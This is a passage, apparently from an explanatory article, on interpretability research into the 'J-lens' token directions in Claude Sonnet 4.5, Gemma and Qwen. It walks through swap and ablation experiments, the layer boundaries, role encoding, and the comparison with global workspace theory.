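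The vocabulary can also help when it has a single token for a concept. Qwen's has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean", for which an English vocabulary would have none. Nanda's group found these tokens in J-lens readouts of ambiguous sentences, puns and crossword clues. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme, though Nanda describes the findings as preliminary.

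Words with several meanings cause a different problem. Zahedi and colleagues tried to change Gemma's answers by using either lens to swap words in antonym and translation tasks, but succeeded at most 7% of the time. Copying the whole state from a prompt with the new word worked 80–88% of the time, so the state did contain the information. The more dictionary senses a word had, the lower the J-lens tended to rank it at its own position. This fits Ostrow and colleagues' account of averaging, because a word such as "flat", with 24 listed senses, has different effects in different texts.

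In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain no concepts of this kind or whether the average Jacobian is too crude an approximation across so many layers. The early readings of US states in Gemma suggest that the boundary varies by model and concept. Even in the middle layers, some top tokens made no sense to the researchers, who have not measured how often this happens. The texts used to fit the lens can also affect the readout. *Sparse Readout Prism* changed the apparent language of a readout by fitting the lens on Chinese instead of English.

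A concept that the lens shows may also play no part in the answer. In the Dallas question, *Texas* appears at the city's name and, from layer 23, at the last token. Swapping *Texas* for another state at the last token produced that state's capital for at most 8% of the US pairs, although the same swap at the city's name usually worked. Nanda expects many false positives when people use the J-lens to investigate a model's behaviour, and recommends using it to suggest explanations that other methods can then test.

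## Claude Sonnet 4.5: token directions as a route for intermediate results

The J-lens can show concepts that a model doesn't use for its answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of a model's intermediate work depends on the lens's token directions, again mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### About 25 directions at a time

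Enough token directions can reproduce almost any state, so Gurnee and colleagues limit how many can be combined. They define the J-space as the set of states that can be made by adding positive amounts of at most k token directions, and usually set k to 25 or less. The combination nearest to a given state is that state's J-space component, and the rest of the state is the remainder.

If the token directions in the three-word network are the output rows for cat, dog and car, then with k = 1 the J-space consists of three half-lines from the origin, pointing right for cat, up for dog and left for car. The point nearest to the middle state (0.7, 0.8) is (0, 0.8), on the half-line for dog, which leaves a remainder of (0.7, 0). With k = 2, the J-space covers the whole upper half of the plane, so there is no remainder. The size of the remainder therefore depends on k, and the remainder can point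 along a token direction, as it does for cat when k = 1.

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many token directions are active at once by adding them to the fit until the next one helped less than a random direction would. The typical number was about 25 in the middle layers. These directions accounted for at most 10% of the variance of the states beyond what random directions explain.

Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because several can stand for related words. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark", the readout included *whale*, *fish*, *submarine* and *ocean*. In long lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared anywhere in the middle layers, and only one or two appeared in any single layer.

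### Swapping part of a concept

To find out which part of a state matters, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each of many concepts. They prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by the concept, recorded the state just before its reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. With k = 16, the J-space component of such a vector typically accounted for 6–7% of its variance.

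They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it in one word. While the model ran, they replaced the item it had chosen with another. Swapping only the J-space components brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainders. When they used the new item's own token direction directly, the figure was 88%.

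All these changes had the same length. A component with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so equalizing the lengths made it nearly four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it was in the original vector. The result therefore shows that a change of a given size has far more effect along token directions than elsewhere, but not how much each part contributes in an ordinary run.

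The remainder's 5% effect could also have passed through the token directions, if later layers detected the concept in the remainder and wrote it to those directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the swap while clamping the state's components along the relevant token directions to their values from an unmodified run. When they did this at every position and layer, the remaining effect disappeared.

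But this experiment is close to circular, because the J-lens selects directions that raise a word's score and the test counts how often that score rises. In the last layers, token directions nearly coincide with the rows of W_U, so clamping the new item's direction there could stop the model from naming the item regardless of the route the concept had taken. Gurnee and colleagues accept that some link between the J-lens and what a model can report follows from how the lens is built. A better test involves a concept that the model uses but never outputs.

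### From spider to ant

One such prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer, 8, depends on "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the output. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged *spider* and *ant* in the state h at every position:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).

The two columns of V are the token directions for *spider* and *ant*. The vector c holds the amounts of each that best fit h, and σ exchanges those amounts. In the three-word network, the same operation on *cat* and *dog* turns (0.7, 0.8) into (0.8, 0.7). The swap leaves everything in the state outside the plane of the two directions unchanged. After the swap of *spider* and *ant*, the model's top answer was 6.

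On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer implied by the new concept 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. This suggests that the intermediate swap doesn't work merely because related words share directions, which Nanda suspected was behind the ambiguous results on Qwen. If it did, swapping *France* for *China* would also move the state from *Paris* towards *Beijing* without any second step, and both swaps should work at about the same depth.

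The result of a small decision task is even harder to explain by shared directions. The prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told the model that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to decide whether to repeat the choice, then reply with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as *repeat* in the happy version and *switch* in the sad one. Swapping these directions reversed the model's choice in both versions. The word "repeat" favours the letter A only because of the history in that prompt, so later layers must have combined the two.

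Gurnee and colleagues also represented intermediate concepts without using the J-lens. For each concept, they averaged states from prompts that implied it in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the result as before, with k = 25, and ran swaps on 90 two-step questions.

| What they swapped | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
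| Token directions | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's token directions clamped | 6% |

This is better evidence about routing than the naming task because the swapped concept isn't the answer, but the contrast is much smaller. The remainder changed more than a quarter of the answers, though most of that effect depended on token directions further along. The clamp may still have blocked some answers directly, since 25 words associated with China could well include *Beijing*.

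Some of the remainder may also belong to the same route but have no single token. The tokenizer splits "Tchaikovsky" into pieces, for example, so no single token direction stands for the composer of Swan Lake. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped Tchaikovsky for Beethoven along directions built from the states that precede whole words, the model changed its answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. Swapping the first fragments of the two names could not produce this change.

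If token directions are a common format for intermediate results, one swap should also work for many different questions. Exchanging *France* for *China* changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps on countries worked, but none of the 48 on number words did. Swaps failed most often where the original concept was only weakly present along its token direction.

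Yet when Opus 4.5 calculated "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the J-lens ranked 21, then 42, then 49 first at successively later layers. Nanda counts this sequence among the most convincing results. Activation patching confirmed that these depths matter for the calculation, but not that the calculation uses the token directions for those numbers. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the model carries small numbers outside the J-space or along directions that their tokens match poorly.

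### Connections to earlier and later weights

If many parts of the network share a format, this should also be visible in the weights. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions of length 1 into the next feed-forward layer and compared the length of the output with the typical length for random directions. In the middle layers, token directions produced outputs about ten times as long as random directions did. The directions in which the previous layer's neurons write produced outputs close to the random length.

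They also tested how widely the token directions connect to neurons. For each neuron, they found the closest match to its weights in a pool of half token directions and half weight directions from neurons in adjacent layers. The closest match was a token direction for about 15% of neurons in the early layers and 60–65% in the middle layers.

They looked for attention heads that carry a set of directions from one position to another strongly and without confusing them with one another. The best heads for token directions carried them more strongly and with less confusion than the best heads for several control sets did for theirs. One control was a randomly rotated copy of the token directions, which keeps the angles between them but breaks their relationship to the weights.

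Removing the top 1% of these heads disrupted what the J-lens showed. In the most affected layers, 67% of the readout's top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when the researchers removed random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. In another experiment, the researchers added a token direction to the states of a prompt and asked the model whether it noticed an inserted thought. Removing the heads cut the rate at which it named the right concept from 54% to 9%.

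Part of the connection to later weights follows from the definition of the J-lens. A token direction is an average gradient through the later layers, so it tends to align with directions those layers respond to. The rotated copy shows that this alignment is real, but not that it is stronger than the definition requires. Connections to earlier weights are more informative, because the Jacobian at a layer doesn't depend on the layers before it. Token directions also overlapped with the output weights of the preceding feed-forward layer well above chance. This suggests that layers write intermediate results in directions that later layers can use, as a shared basis requires.

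### Tasks that survive ablation

To see what the model can do without the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest token directions at every position, over a narrower or wider range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next words, so that the removal would not simply block its answer.

With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, simple ciphers and trivia questions also fell sharply, to well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Yet the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams, judging sentiment or grammar, picking the odd one out, and finding an answer in a passage. Scores on grade-school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

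Gurnee and colleagues conclude that flexible reasoning needs the J-space and more automatic processing doesn't. The mathematics result fits, because written steps can replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise hold internally. But in all the tasks where performance held up under the ablation, the model could also choose a label or find its answer in the prompt, while in most of those where performance fell, it had to supply words of its own. Trivia questions fit the original explanation poorly, since Gurnee and colleagues call recalling one fact automatic. The ablation spares likely next words, but this protects only the next token, so it may also remove words that the model needs a little later.

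Two experiments avoid this problem by using the same information for different tasks. In the first, the model read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and the researchers swapped *Spanish* for *French* along the token directions at the question. When asked for the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. The J-lens showed *Spanish* about equally often in every task, so seeing *Spanish* in a readout was a poor guide to whether the model was using it.

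The second experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. When asked for the width of one passage, the model answered 46. After a swap that replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties, it answered 65. The swap also changed its answer from F to S when it was asked only for the first letter of the number. When the model was just continuing the text, it broke lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens, so the swap had little to replace and made no difference. The line breaks show that the model was tracking the width in some other form.

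The results on eight Spanish-style passages and eleven fixed-width ones were similar. They support the claim that a model can hold the same information in more than one format and moves it into token directions for some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks those will be.

### Where the meaningful layers begin

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space seems to carry intermediate results from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. At around 38%, the readouts become more peaked, and the same words start to rank highest across several neighbouring positions. After 92%, the readouts mostly show the next token.

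All these measurements use the J-lens, which may simply be too crude for the early layers, so Gurnee and colleagues also looked for the boundary by another method. They replaced a country's input embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings,

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A,

and increased α from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured where the state lay on the line between the states for the two unmixed countries. In early layers, it moved gradually as α increased. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

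This is good evidence that something in the network changes near that depth, but it doesn't show that earlier layers have no concepts for later layers to use. The J-lens itself showed the names of unmixed countries after only a few layers, though these may have been little more than repetitions of names in the input. Repetition can't explain the US states that Zahedi and colleagues found in Gemma's early layers, because the prompts had not named them.

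Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B found a similar but less tidy division into groups of layers, with two or three overlapping groups in the middle. The 38% figure is therefore best taken as an estimate for Sonnet 4.5 with this lens.

### Who did what to whom

A list of active words doesn't show how the words relate. *Doctor*, *nurse* and *treat* could describe either person treating the other. Gurnee and colleagues name this as a limitation. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested it on three open models in *A Bag of Concepts?* They trained linear classifiers to tell from the model's state at the end of a sentence whether a given person had acted or been acted upon, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

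| What the classifier received | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Remainder | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of the same size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space component | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The J-space component, built from 16 token directions, gave less information about roles than 16 random directions, even with more flexible classifiers. At this position, the classifiers also failed on pairs of people they had not seen in training, which limits what the high scores show.

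Removing the ten strongest token directions at the person's name had less consistent effects across models. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on questions about who did what fell from 99% to 74%, while the model could still tell which person matched a professional description. In Qwen, accuracy fell only from 79.0% to 76.8%, even though the edit was about five times as large as the random edit used for comparison. The smaller Gemma model got worse at both kinds of question, which makes its result hard to interpret. Dawlah and colleagues argue that the positive result in one model makes the negative ones trustworthy, but a test that detects an effect in one model may miss it in another.

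They also tried to change the roles by steering, which failed. That failure is weak evidence, because a separate check that swapped one person for another along token directions had almost no effect in any of the three models. The classifier results are more persuasive, and suggest that token directions can carry "spider" to the layers that use it, while much of the information about who did what to whom is carried in some other way.

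### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space through global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. According to the theory, the brain has many specialized processes working in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that all of them can use. The J-space is also small, and many parts of the network use its contents. But within a single pass, a transformer has no counterpart to the brain's recurrent loops, and the study did not find clearly separate specialized processes. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

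Nanda is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, which the J-space approximates, but has no strong opinion on the analogy with the brain. The swaps and ablations don't depend on that analogy, and neither does Gurnee and colleagues' explanation for the link with words. Their explanation is that a language model can act only by producing tokens, so a format close to its vocabulary needs little translation. If that is right, models that also generate images may hold some of their intermediate results in a visual format.
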